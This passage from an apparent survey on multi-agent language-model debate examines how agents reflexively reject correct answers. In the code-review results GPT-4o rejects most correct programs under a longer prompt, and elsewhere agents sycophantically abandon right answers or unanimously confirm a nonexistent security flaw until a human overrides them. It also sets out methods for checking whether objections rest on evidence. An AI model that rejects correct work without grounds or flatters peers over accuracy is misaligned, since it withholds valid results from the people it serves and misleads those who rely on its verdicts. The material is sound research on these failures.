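The table gives results for MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, with just over 500 pairs of programs. Sensitivity and criterion are calculated from the published error rates, with a rejection counted as an objection. The arrows run from the verdict-only prompt to the full prompt.

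| Model | Correct code rejected, verdict only | With explanation | Full prompt | Sensitivity, d' | Criterion, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 1.66 → 1.69 | −0.44 → −0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% | 1.29 → 1.29 | −0.86 → −0.96 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% | 1.34 → 1.06 | −0.95 → −1.18 |
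| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% | 1.14 → 0.89 | −1.23 → −1.63 |

Even with the simplest prompt, every model rejected at least a third of the correct programs. The full prompt made all five reject more. Adding only a request for an explanation sharply raised false rejections for GPT-4o and Llama but lowered them for Mistral.

GPT-4o changed the most. With the verdict-only prompt, it rejected 184 correct programs and accepted 19 buggy ones. With the full prompt, it rejected 451 correct programs and accepted almost no buggy ones. That is about 14 extra false rejections for each extra bug caught, which makes sense only where a missed bug is very harmful.

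For the other four models, the full prompt lowered the criterion, while the changes in sensitivity were within the margin of error. GPT-4o's sensitivity is harder to estimate because it accepted few buggy programs. When the prompt asked for an explanation, it accepted none. A standard correction for zero counts puts its sensitivity at about 2.45, up from 2.15, with a large margin of error. Its criterion fell from −0.71 to −1.87. The longer prompts seem to have made the models more likely to reject programs without making them better at finding bugs.

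The paired programs also show how much of this rejection was reflexive. With the explanation prompt, GPT-4o rejected every buggy program and 74.1% of the correct ones, so on about three-quarters of the tasks it rejected the program whether or not it had the bug.

Both longer prompts require the verdict first. If the models wrote their answers in that order, writing the explanation can't have led them to reject. The instruction to follow the verdict with an explanation or a fix was apparently enough to cause the rejections.

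Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons given for 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an example of an input that would fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that wasn't in the task, and 12% misread a real one. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of these rejections are probably honest mistakes, but a debating agent that made the same objections would be challenging correct answers with explanations that sound specific enough to persuade its peers.

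### A lean towards "no"

The reviewers had to answer "no" to reject a program, so a preference for the word itself could look like fault-finding. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested models for the opposite preference, the tendency of people answering surveys to agree with whatever statement they are shown.

He asked five models questions about legal texts that had two possible answers, wording each question in several ways. A neutral version might ask whether a clause is "Valid" or "Void". Others ask "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, all five models chose the second option ("Void" here) more often when they had to express it as "no". GPT-4o chose it 1,265 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version and 2,145 times in the plain yes-or-no version. The results in German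 and Polish showed no clear pattern.

Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The crucial evidence for this comes from the "disagree" questions, because "no" there means that the clause is valid. GPT-4o answered "no" to 1,476 of them, which Braun counts as an increase over the 1,265 neutral answers for the second option. But in the "disagree" questions "no" stands for the first option, which GPT-4o had chosen 2,129 times. By that comparison, "no" became less common for GPT-4o and for the other four models.

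Braun's counts are therefore more consistent with the models becoming more likely to reject a statement, however he phrased the question. This would matter more for debate than a preference for one word, since an agent asked whether its peer is right is also judging a statement. But the explanation could be more mundane. The models may have been confused by the double negative in "Do you disagree?", and the neutral questions always listed the same option first, which could have led the models to choose it more often.

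Dong and colleagues found that a few models preferred the word "no", but that can't explain Llama 3.1 70B's answers about directions. A model that just favoured "no" would have agreed with peers who said no, but Llama opposed its peers nearly every time.

### Possible causes

Attachment to an earlier answer is the best-tested explanation, because *When Identity Skews Debate* removed the labels and measured what changed. This explanation applies only when an agent can see its own earlier answer. The code reviewers hadn't given an earlier answer, and Llama 3.1 70B answered each question in a new conversation that didn't show the answer it had given alone.

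The main possible explanation for the reviewers' behaviour is that their task presupposes faults. In an earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) suggest that a model asked to explain and fix code assumes that something needs fixing. They wrote two prompts without the fixing step. One has the model list the requirements and check the code against each. The other has it describe what the program should do and what the code does, then compare the two. In 14 of 18 comparisons across three benchmarks, the three models tested recognised more correct programs with these prompts than with the verdict-only prompt. With the second prompt, the share of correct programs that GPT-4o recognised on HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, rose from 52.4% to 85.4%.

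This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it. The new prompts changed several things besides removing the fix, and the study used only correct code, so a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. The published version of the full prompt also introduces the model as a senior engineer who specialises in code review, and comparing prompts that ask for different outputs doesn't isolate the effect of that role. The baseline also varied between studies. With a verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of correct HumanEval programs in the earlier study and 26.2% in the later one.

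Group labels can also lower conformity. Soffer and colleagues told models that they belonged to Group Blue. The models conformed to a wrong majority 16.4% of the time when it also belonged to Group Blue, but only 4.2% of the time when it belonged to Group Green. The labels carried no information about who was right, so the models had no good reason to trust Group Green less. They would presumably discount right answers from Group Green too, although the researchers didn't test that. A designer who names one team "proposers" and another "critics" could create a similar divide by accident.

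A conversation can also set a pattern for the model to continue. Weng and colleagues attribute some of their models' errors to distrust of peers who had been wrong in earlier rounds. But the scripted history also included the model's own turns, all of which dissented from a unanimous group. A model continuing this pattern would dissent again even when the group was right. The study didn't include a history that showed the peers' wrong answers without the model's own, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

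Training is the most natural explanation for differences between models, but also the least tested. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B are the same size and come from the same developer, yet peers that were right helped the first and hurt the second, probably because of something in how Meta trained them. Weng and colleagues mention the newer model's larger dataset and its training on longer texts, but couldn't vary either. For the group labels, Soffer and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that models learn the habit from human writing, where people often trust insiders and doubt outsiders. The sycophancy experiment described earlier shows that training can produce a habit of rejecting true information, but nobody has shown that it did so in Llama 3.1.

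## How to check whether a disagreement rests on evidence

Weng and colleagues could see that Llama 3.1 70B habitually opposed its peers only because they tested it with both right and wrong peers. Most debates run once, so a reader needs another way to tell whether an objection rests on evidence. Six kinds of check can help, ranging from matching a quotation against a text to running an experiment, but an ungrounded objection can pass any one of them.

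### Matching quotations against the source

The easiest check is to make debaters quote the text they rely on and have a program look for each quotation in the source. Chen and colleagues built this into their collaborative protocol, in which two models debate whether another model's response contains an error. Each debater had to mark two to four quotations from the requirements the response was meant to meet. The program labelled a quotation verified if it matched the text exactly and unverified otherwise. Chen and colleagues warned the judge not to trust unverified quotations, including anything in ordinary quotation marks.

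A match shows that the quoted words are in the source, but not that they support the objection. Suppose the task was to write a word problem with "at least one fraction", and the response contains exactly one. A debater could quote this requirement accurately and still be wrong to object that the problem needs more fractions. Chen and colleagues describe the fake evidence in competitive debates as debaters misinterpreting the task's requirements, and an exact quotation doesn't prevent that. The check can also reject sound objections, because a paraphrase or a changed comma makes a quotation unverified.

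The check made almost no difference to accuracy in the experiments. With Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini as debaters, removing it lowered the average F2 score from 86.20 to 86.15. The score fell by 0.7 points on fact verification, where the debaters had a passage to quote, and rose by 0.7 on judging whether questions were answerable, which depends more on general knowledge. Both changes could easily be due to chance, because each task had only 140 responses. The debaters may have quoted accurately anyway, or the labels may have had little effect on the judge's decisions.

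A stricter check compares the reason for an objection with an error that people have already identified. Chen and colleagues did this with debates between Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1 about model-written mathematics problems. Their published scores imply that the judge reported an error in 84 of the 87 faulty responses. But the debates identified only 29% to 58% of the errors that human annotators had marked, depending on the type of error, so many of the correct verdicts seem to have rested on some other reason. The judge also reported an error in about 34 of the 53 responses that had none, so a report of an error raised the chance that a response was faulty only from 62% to 71%.

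This stricter check needs annotated errors, which are rare outside benchmarks. The annotators may also have missed some errors, so a debater's reason could be sound even if it differs from theirs.

### Changing the claim or removing the reasons

The most direct check is to replace the peer's wrong answer with the right one, keep the question and instructions the same, and run the agent again in a new conversation. If the agent objects to both answers equally often, its objections don't depend on which answer is right. A variant keeps the peer's claim but removes the reasons for it.

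*Not All Flips Are Conformity* provides a design for this kind of comparison, but it studies agents that move towards their peers' answers, so the design has to be adapted to study disagreement. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They disagreed on 1,048, of which 1,040 had complete data, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again under three conditions, starting from its first answer each time and using a separate call for each condition.

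| Condition | What the agent saw | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Its own first answer | 36.98% |
| Stance only | Its own answer and its peers' answers | 46.85% |
| Full reasoning | Its own answer and its peers' answers and reasons | 50.56% |

Tracking the same agent across the conditions is more informative than comparing totals. Of the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer under self-reflection, it switched to a peer's answer in 960 (29.3%) when it saw the peers' answers without reasons. In another 487 pairs, the agent kept its answer both under self-reflection and when it saw answers without reasons, and adopted a peer's answer only when it could read the reasons.

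A model that responds to reasons can still be persuaded by bad ones. Of those 487 switches, 146 corrected a wrong answer, 166 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time both after self-reflection and after full reasoning. Compared with self-reflection, reading the peers' reasons changed 107 group answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong.

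A researcher could adapt the design by counting objections instead of switches and showing the agent a right and a wrong version of each claim, with and without reasons. If the agent disputes a bare claim but accepts it with a sound derivation, the derivation probably changed its response. If it disputes a wrong claim with or without reasons, it may be objecting reflexively or it may know the answer. The right version can separate these explanations, because an agent that knows the answer should accept it.

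One run of each version isn't enough. Suppose an agent ignores the claim and objects at random 80% of the time. It will pass by luck, objecting to the wrong version and accepting the right one, in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of comparisons. Real models also vary between runs. In one test, GPT-4o answered each of 198 difficult science questions three times under identical conditions, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed. Repeating each version many times and comparing the rates of objection makes a lucky pass less likely.

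The wording also has to stay the same. Given a fixed earlier answer, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. A baseline from one model also can't be used for another. Under self-reflection on MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%.

An agent may also react to the mere presence of an explanation. The researchers chose 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed prone to giving up a right answer. They then had one scripted peer support a wrong answer in four ways. The table shows the share of cases in which each model adopted that answer.

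| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer and an assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer and generic text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer and plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

If an agent drops an objection after reading its peer's reasons, a researcher can replace the reasons with filler of the same length and see whether the agent still drops the objection. This check is useful because, in this study, generic text with no argument made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer than a bare assertion did, though it made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to. The generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, which may explain part of the difference.

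The number of peers behind each answer also has to stay constant. Otherwise, an agent that drops its objection may be responding only to how many peers support each answer. In another test with scripted peers, GPT-4o's accuracy was 14.0% when one of four peers was right and 61.2% when two were.

An ungrounded objection can still pass if the two versions of the claim differ in something besides correctness. For example, an agent might object to whichever version sounds less confident. An agent that always keeps its first answer can also pass when that answer is right, because it will dispute the wrong version and accept the right one without examining either. The researcher can detect this by including questions that the agent first got wrong, since it will then dispute the right version.

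### Having a model rate the reasoning

Swapping a wrong claim for a right one requires an answer key. Where there isn't one, researchers often have another model rate the arguments. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) did this for debates about school essays in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*. Two GPT-4o mini debaters discussed one trait of an essay, with an Advocate arguing for its strengths and a Skeptic arguing for its weaknesses. GPT-5 mini then gave each argument from one to three points for following instructions, for justifying its claims and for citing specific passages. An argument with a severe failure, such as invented evidence, received a total score of zero.

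The rating for citing evidence barely distinguished between arguments, since 93.1% of them got full marks. The debaters may well have cited real passages nearly every time, but a reflexive Skeptic could do that too, because almost any essay contains something to criticise. The rating for following instructions depended partly on whether the debater stayed in its role, so a Skeptic could get full marks by finding fault with every essay and lose points for admitting that one was excellent.

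Keramati and colleagues also tested whether the ratings could be predicted from the probabilities that the debater assigned to its own words as it wrote them. Researchers often treat high probabilities as a sign of confidence. Keramati and colleagues tried many summaries of these probabilities and reported the best, so the figures below probably slightly overstate how well the probabilities predict the ratings.

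| | Advocate | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with overall rating | 0.379 and 0.320 | 0.208 and 0.196 |
| Correlation with rating for citing evidence | 0.242 and 0.336 | 0.114 and 0.092 |
| Chance of telling a severe failure from another argument | 85% and 76% | 64% and 63% |

Each cell gives one figure for each of the two sets of essays. In the last row, guessing would score 50%. Probabilities were a weaker guide to the Skeptic's arguments, which matter most here, than to the Advocate's. Keramati and colleagues attribute this to the different ways the two debaters failed. The Advocate exaggerated or invented evidence, and its probabilities tended to look unusual when it did. The Skeptic mostly broke procedural rules, for example by commenting on the placeholders that hid names in the essays.

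The best predictor of the Skeptic's ratings was how much the probabilities varied over the first three tokens. The Skeptic wrote those tokens before citing anything, so we can learn little from them about the evidence that followed.

The study compared probabilities with another model's ratings and did not test whether the criticisms were accurate. A false objection that is fluent, confident and full of quotations could do well on both measures. Before relying on a judge model, a researcher can have it rate objections to claims whose truth is known. If objections to true claims score as highly as objections to false ones, the ratings cannot be used to tell the two kinds of objection apart.

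### Tracking shared and surviving evidence

A model can also rate how a whole group disagrees. *DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) compared such ratings with known answers. Five agents, all running Qwen3.5-27B with prompts for different reasoning styles, answered 2,750 questions without seeing one another's work and disagreed on 1,624. For each disagreement, the same model read all five explanations and scored their structure, including how much evidence the majority and minority shared, how much new information the minority added, and whether the two sides' reasoning diverged early, midway or only at the conclusion.

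Jiang used these scores to predict whether the majority was right. Given one question that the majority got right and one that it got wrong, the scores correctly told them apart 80.2% of the time on average, compared with 77.0% for the size of the majority alone. On yes-or-no questions that divided the agents closely, the majority was right 60.3% of the time when the agents shared most of their evidence and diverged only at the end. When they shared little evidence, it was right 25% of the time, but that was two of only eight questions. On this benchmark, how certain the majority sounded was the most useful score after the vote itself, ahead of how much evidence the agents shared.

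Low overlap is a good reason to read the minority's argument, but it doesn't mean the argument is sound. An agent can lower the overlap by bringing up something irrelevant or invented, and this may also earn it a high score for new information because the scoring model sees only the agents' explanations. One of Jiang's agents had a devil's-advocate prompt to look for reasons why the obvious answer might be wrong, so some of the disagreement came from the design.

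Evidence can also disappear as a debate goes on. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured this with a method called DelibTrace. They broke the background of a disputed issue into short factual statements and marked as critical those whose omission could change the conclusion. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. After each round, a model checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages. The table shows how many critical facts any agent still mentioned when the agents discussed news stories and could all read one another's messages.

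| Model | Before discussion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 99.9% | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 99.8% | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% |

Most of GPT-4.1's loss of critical facts came from the discussion. Agents that went through three rounds without reading one another's messages lost only 19.2%.

If the facts behind an objection have dropped out of the debate, the other agents can no longer use them to assess it. Continued disagreement does not show that the facts are still in the debate. When Wan and colleagues prompted agents to be stubborn, the agents' positions stayed much more varied, but they retained about as few facts as they did without that prompt.

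An ungrounded objection can pass this check if it includes a relevant fact that had no influence on the model's decision to disagree. The method also depends on which facts are labeled critical, and human annotators agreed with only about 77% of those labels.

Going back to the source helps, as an experiment by Wan and colleagues shows. They gave one agent misinformation about a news story and the others true but partial information. After the discussion, 58.9% of the groups' final outputs repeated the misinformation, although GPT-4.1 had identified all of it when it could read the original article.

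### Checking whether the claims conflict

Two agents can appear to disagree when both are right. If one says that a drug lowers blood pressure in people over 60 and the other replies that it did nothing for people under 40, the reply may be true and well sourced, but it doesn't contradict the first claim. A reviewer can check for this by writing out what each claim covers, including the population, measure and conditions, and asking whether both could be true.

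*Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) introduces a language called Lara that lets a computer do part of this check. An author pairs each claim with a formal version. For example, improves(M, accuracy, D) means that method M improves accuracy on data of type D. The author also lists the evidence, the arguments and any objections, and must specify whether each objection attacks a conclusion, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. An attack on a conclusion is valid only if the rules define the conclusion and the statement used against it as contraries. A finding about another type of data therefore doesn't contradict the claim about D unless the rules define the two as contraries.

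The checker then gives each claim one of four statuses:

- Justified: at least one complete argument for the claim survives all objections.
- Defeated: the claim has complete arguments, but objections have overturned all of them.
- Contested: no argument for the claim has won, but at least one is still undecided.
- Gap: nobody has given a complete argument for the claim.

In He and Liu's main example, method M scores 0.74 and an older method scores 0.71. The author claims that M improves accuracy on D, but the rules require evidence from other data to support that conclusion. Without it, the claim's status is "gap". In a second version, the author supplies the evidence but also declares an objection, based on an earlier experiment in which the improvement vanished when the data changed. The claim is now defeated, though the statement that 0.71 is less than 0.74 remains justified. In a debate,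 an agent could fairly object that M's advantage is unproven, but it would be wrong to dispute the scores. The statuses also distinguish the objection that a claim hasn't been shown from the objection that it is false.

The checker catches objections with invalid targets. He and Liu ran it on 655 test programs, some with deliberate faults. When they switched off the rules about what an objection may attack, the checker accepted 32 programs with invalid attacks that it would otherwise have rejected.

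But the checker can't verify that the formal version of a claim matches the original wording or that the evidence is accurate. An agent that misstates its peer's claim can validly attack the misstatement. The checker also begins by accepting every argument that nobody has attacked, so an unsupported objection, such as an assertion that the data changed, could defeat a claim until someone answers it, unless the rules exclude bare assertions as evidence.

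He and Liu haven't tested how reliably language models can write these programs, so for now a person or a model will usually have to compare the claims informally. Even that would catch some false challenges. Jin and Chen's code reviewers, for instance, sometimes rejected correct programs for breaking requirements that weren't in the task.

### Testing the claim outside the debate

Running the program, repeating the calculation or taking a measurement can settle some disputes without more argument. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search in which teams of agents looked for defects in software and technical standards. Some agents had instructions to disprove each reported defect.

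Early in the search, the reviewers unanimously agreed that the software had a security flaw, but the flaw did not exist. Agarwal is inconsistent about how many agents endorsed it, giving the number as more than 80 in the introduction. In the detailed account, ten dedicated reviewers confirmed the flaw during a campaign involving more than 80 agents. Another agent, which had no record of the discussion, then ran the software on three test cases, and the behaviour the reviewers had predicted did not occur. The reviewers had all made the same mistaken assumption, so their number added little to the evidence.

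Agarwal then required a practical test before any security flaw was reported. When there was nothing to run, as with the wording of a programming standard, he relied on outside decisions, such as whether the responsible committee accepted the report.

An outside test can show whether a claim is correct under the conditions tested, regardless of what the agents believe, but the test itself can be faulty. One of Agarwal's tests seemed to confirm a flaw because it measured its own calculations instead of the software's behaviour. A similar error could make an objection look correct when it has no evidence behind it.

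Tests also help only if someone thinks a claim is worth testing. Agarwal's reviewers once unanimously rejected a real flaw because they thought nobody could trigger it in practice. The flaw was kept only because a human overrode them and had another agent look again. The process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws, but Agarwal did not measure how many of the rejected ones were real, so the number of false challenges is unknown.

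Even a perfect test shows only which side was right, and a reflexive objection can be right by luck. To find out whether the objection depended on the evidence, a researcher must also change the claim and check whether the model still objects.

### One disputed claim, three checks

Suppose several agents are discussing how Python 3 rounds numbers. Their reference text reads: "Rounds to the nearest whole number. A half goes to the nearest even number." One agent says round(2.5) gives 2 because 2 is the nearest even number. Another objects that the answer is 3 because halves always go up, and quotes "Rounds to the nearest whole number".

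The quotation matches the text, so the objection passes an automatic source check. But anyone who reads the next sentence in the source will see that the objector left out the rule that decides the question.

The objector may have misread the text, or it may object to any answer. To find out which, we run it ten more times on the original claim and ten times on a version in which the peer answers 3 and gives a reason. An agent that objects because it rounds halves up would dispute 2 and accept 3. If the objector disputes each answer in nine of ten runs, its objection is almost certainly reflexive.

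Finally, we run the line of code. It gives 2, so the peer was right and the objection was a false challenge. If the peer had said 3, running the code would have shown that the objector was right, and only swapping the claim would have shown that it would have objected to the correct answer too.

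## Instructions that set how much agents disagree

The simplest way to get more objections from agents is to ask for them in general terms, for example by telling them to disagree on every point or to agree 90% of the time. Such an instruction applies to the whole debate rather than to particular claims, so an agent can follow it without examining anything. Researchers have tried several versions since 2023. The wording reliably changes how much agents disagree, but its effect on accuracy varies with the task and the model.

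### From full consensus to constant disagreement

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues varied how adversarial the debate was by adding one of four instructions to the text that introduces it.

| Level | Instruction, in short |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reach full consensus on every point |
| 1 | Disagree for most of the debate, with a little consensus on minor points |
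| 2 (default) | No need to agree fully, because the aim is to find the correct answer |
| 3 | Disagree on every point, with no consensus at all |

Liang and colleagues measured translation quality rather than accuracy, using 200 Chinese sentences with ambiguous words. In one sentence, the phrase for destroying an enemy division literally means "eating up" the division. Good translations required some disagreement, and a moderate level produced the best ones. Agents told to disagree on every point did so in 98.8% of exchanges and scored below the best. The researchers suspect that constant disagreement turns a debate into a contest, though they didn't test this.

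The four levels aren't ordered by how much disagreement they ask for, since level 1 asks for more than level 2. Only level 2 mentions finding the correct answer, and that reminder could explain level 2's advantage over level 3 just as well as its milder request for disagreement could. The negative agent also had a separate instruction to disagree with the affirmative side. If that instruction stayed in place throughout, it contradicted level 0, which told the agents to reach consensus. The researchers also chose sentences whose obvious translation is wrong, which favors disagreement.

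Level 3 also differs from the "stubborn" prompts that Du and colleagues tried, because an agent that trusts its own solution can still accept a peer's answer that matches it.

### Agreeing a set percentage of the time

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Should we be going MAD?*, used a number instead of graded wordings, telling agents "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" and varying X from 0 to 100. They tried this instruction in Du and colleagues' cooperative protocol, in Liang and colleagues' adversarial one, and in ChatEval, where agents discuss a question either in turn or simultaneously. In the adversarial protocol, only the agent assigned to disagree received the instruction. Most of their experiments used GPT-3.5.

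Smit and colleagues already had reason to think that the second agent in the adversarial protocol disagreed too much. Averaged over all their datasets, the protocol's final answers were less accurate than the first agent's opening answers. They attribute the drop to the second agent, which contradicted the first even when the first was right.

On 376 questions from the US medical licensing exam, changing the percentage improved the adversarial protocol by about 15% and the cooperative one by about 5%, though the smaller gain could be noise in a test of this size. ChatEval hardly changed. The researchers then applied the 90% setting to the adversarial protocol on the full MedQA test of 1,273 questions. The protocol's best score there had been 58%, the lowest of any method, compared with 65% for Medprompt, which pools several reasoned answers without debate. With the 90% setting, it scored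 higher than every other method. But the 376 questions were a subset of MedQA, so the researchers may have tuned the setting partly on questions they later used to test it.

Asking for more agreement produced more agreement in the first round. More agreement improved accuracy on MedQA and on PubMedQA, another medical dataset, but reduced it on the trick arithmetic questions from Liang and colleagues' study, where the obvious answer is usually wrong. Smit and colleagues used only 50 of those questions, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points. They also offered only two answers to each, so an agent that rejected the wrong one automatically got the right one.

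Wording doesn't always affect answers this much. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), agents debated opinion questions. Hostile instructions made them report much less agreement, but over 90% of their final choices matched their initial ones.

### Why a percentage can't identify wrong claims

An instruction to agree 90% of the time doesn't specify which 10% of claims the agent should reject. The agent usually can't keep count either, because it sees one question at a time and has no record of the others. It can only become more or less willing to object.

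The table uses the earlier example of 100 claims, 60 right and 40 wrong, to show what three agents would do if they met the requested percentage exactly. One always knows whether a claim is right, one has agent A's sensitivity of 1.52, and one objects at random. Each cell gives the number of wrong claims challenged, then the number of right ones.

| Requested agreement | Perfect knowledge | Sensitivity of 1.52 | Random objections |
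|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 and 0 | 9 and 1 | 4 and 6 |
| 60% | 40 and 0 | 29 and 11 | 16 and 24 |
| 50% | 40 and 10 | 33 and 17 | 20 and 30 |
| 10% | 40 and 50 | 40 and 50 | 36 and 54 |

Even the agent with perfect knowledge has to let 30 wrong claims pass at 90% agreement and make 10 false challenges at 50%. It can get everything right only at 60%, because that is the share of claims that are right. A designer would have to know that share in advance, and it changes with the questions and the model. The agreement rate is also a poor measure of quality, since the three agents in each row agree equally often but make very different objections.

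In signal-detection terms, telling an agent what percentage of the time to agree should change its criterion for disagreeing, but not its sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The MedQA results partly fit this account. GPT-3.5 alone answered about 60% of the questions correctly. A second agent that always disagreed would therefore dispute a right answer in about 60% of debates, and in the rest it would still have to find the right answer among the three remaining options. More agreement removes most of those false challenges. But if the second agent always agreed, accuracy would only return to about 60%, and the tuned protocol did better. The remaining gain may come from sound objections, or just from having more than one answer to choose from. Smit and colleagues did not report separately how often the second agent challenged right and wrong answers, which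 would be needed to find out.

### Peacemakers and troublemakers

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues varied agents' personalities instead. They define sycophancy in a debate as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. A sycophantic debater gives up a correct answer to match a peer's wrong one, and a sycophantic judge echoes a polished or confident argument without assessing it.

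The researchers wrote eight system prompts for debaters. The level 1 agent, the "troublemaker", should put accuracy and honesty first, "even if it means disagreeing". The prompts become more diplomatic up to level 5, where the agent should look for common ground. At levels 6 and 7, its priority is to affirm the others' ideas. The level 8 agent, the "peacemaker", should mainly try to please the other agents, at the expense of factual accuracy if necessary.

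Despite its name, the troublemaker is not instructed to oppose anyone. The scale runs from honesty to flattery, so the experiment can show whether reducing sycophancy helps, but not whether asking for opposition does. The prompts also change two things at once, because an agent near the flattery end is allowed to be inaccurate as well as encouraged to agree.

The study uses three measures:

- The disagreement collapse rate covers debates that open with a disagreement in which at least one agent is right. It is the share of these that fail to end with every agent right or, if there is a judge, with the judge choosing the right answer.
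- The negative agreement rate measures how often an agent abandons a right answer during such a disagreement.
- The sycophancy score is a rating from 0 to 100, given by GPT-5 mini, of how far an agent echoes others instead of reasoning independently.

Without a judge, the collapse rate includes debates in which the agents still disagree at the end. An agent that keeps a wrong answer raises the rate as much as one that gives up a right answer, so a high rate isn't evidence of sycophancy by itself. The negative agreement rate is a closer measure of capitulation, and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it correlated strongly with the sycophancy score (0.90). Some of that correlation comes from how sycophancy was scored, because the researchers asked GPT-5 mini to look for agents that changed their answers to match others, and an agent that abandons a right answer has often done that.

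Yao and colleagues first ran five-round debates without any of the eight prompts, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The judge was always Qwen. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, with the collapse rate in brackets.

| Team | Better model alone | Debate without a judge | Debate with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% (62.7%) | 71.1% (45.8%) |
| Two Llama | 62.9% | 62.0% (62.1%) | 65.6% (36.8%) |
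| One Qwen, one Llama | 66.5% | 65.8% (55.3%) | 72.3% (41.6%) |
| Three Qwen | 66.5% | 72.1% (31.7%) | 72.8% (36.4%) |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.5% | 73.0% (27.5%) | 74.2% (36.8%) |

When two agents disagree and one is right, picking one of their opening answers at random would fail 50% of the time. The judge failed in 37% to 46% of these cases, only modestly better. The larger teams also produced more answers, and the study doesn't compare them with a vote.

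The researchers then tested the personas in two-agent CommonsenseQA debates without a judge. They tried every pairing of the eight levels, along with pairings in which one or both agents had no persona.

| Team | No persona | Worst pairing | Best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 83.62% | 81.98% | 83.87% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 81.00% | 78.95% | 82.06% |

The best of 45 pairings raised the Qwen team's score by a quarter of a point, and the best of 81 raised the mixed team's by about one point. Both teams still did worse than a single Qwen agent, which scored 85.50%. Gains this small can easily be luck when researchers pick the best of so many pairings. Personas mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst pairings differed by as much as 5.9 points. The worst pairings there and on CommonsenseQA usually contained highly sycophantic agents, so the study gives stronger evidence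 that peacemakers hurt a team than that troublemakers help one.

Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers. A mixture worked best on CommonsenseQA in a team of one Llama and two Qwen agents. But when one Qwen debated one Llama on the same questions, the team did best when both agents were troublemakers.

Giving the judge a persona made little difference to accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which stayed around 86% to 87% across the eight levels. The judge had to choose one of the debaters' answers, so it couldn't change the outcome when they agreed. Sycophancy scores rose after the first round, so the researchers suggested stopping after two or three rounds.

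### Rewriting the prompt during a debate

*CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) changes the wording of the question only when a debate seems to be going wrong. A specially trained version of GPT-4o rewrites the question if most agents repeat their answers without reaching agreement, if most agents swap answers, or if agents copy a peer's answer along with a very similar explanation.

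To train the rewriter, the researchers gave GPT-4o 150 questions from each dataset, along with the agents' discussions and the right answers. GPT-4o identified three problems with each prompt and wrote three replacements. The researchers tested each replacement nine times and kept the best one, then used the 100 most successful rewrites as training examples. Once trained, the rewriter sees only the original question, so it corrects faults that were common in training and doesn't respond to what the agents have just said.

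Accuracy improved in most tests. On samples of 100 questions, the accuracy of teams of three Llama 3 agents rose from 52% to 70% on ethical judgments and from 68% to 80% on grade-school mathematics, but didn't improve on trivia. For a team of three different models, removing the rewriting step cut average accuracy across six datasets from 75.5% to 60.0%. The rate at which agents copied or swapped answers fell by 7% to 30%.

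Little of this can be credited to wording about disagreement. Pitre and colleagues give one example rewrite for each of the six datasets, and only three mention agreement. In one of these, a question asking which rapper is married to Beyoncé became a request for his stage name in one word, with the addition "don't just agree with other agents". The others clarify the question or solve part of it. The rewrite of a mathematics problem lists the calculations to carry out, and the rewrite of a puzzle about family relationships states that two people are married, which the agents would otherwise have had to infer. The ethics example has no warning about agreement, although the Llama team gained most on that dataset.

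The researchers didn't test the warning by itself. Other versions of it tell agents not to agree "without reason", much like anti-sycophancy instructions for single models. This wording doesn't set a quota for disagreement, because an agent with a good reason may still agree.

### Cooperative and adversarial debate compared

Li and colleagues compared the protocols using five models and up to 500 text questions from each of seven datasets. The table gives average accuracy.

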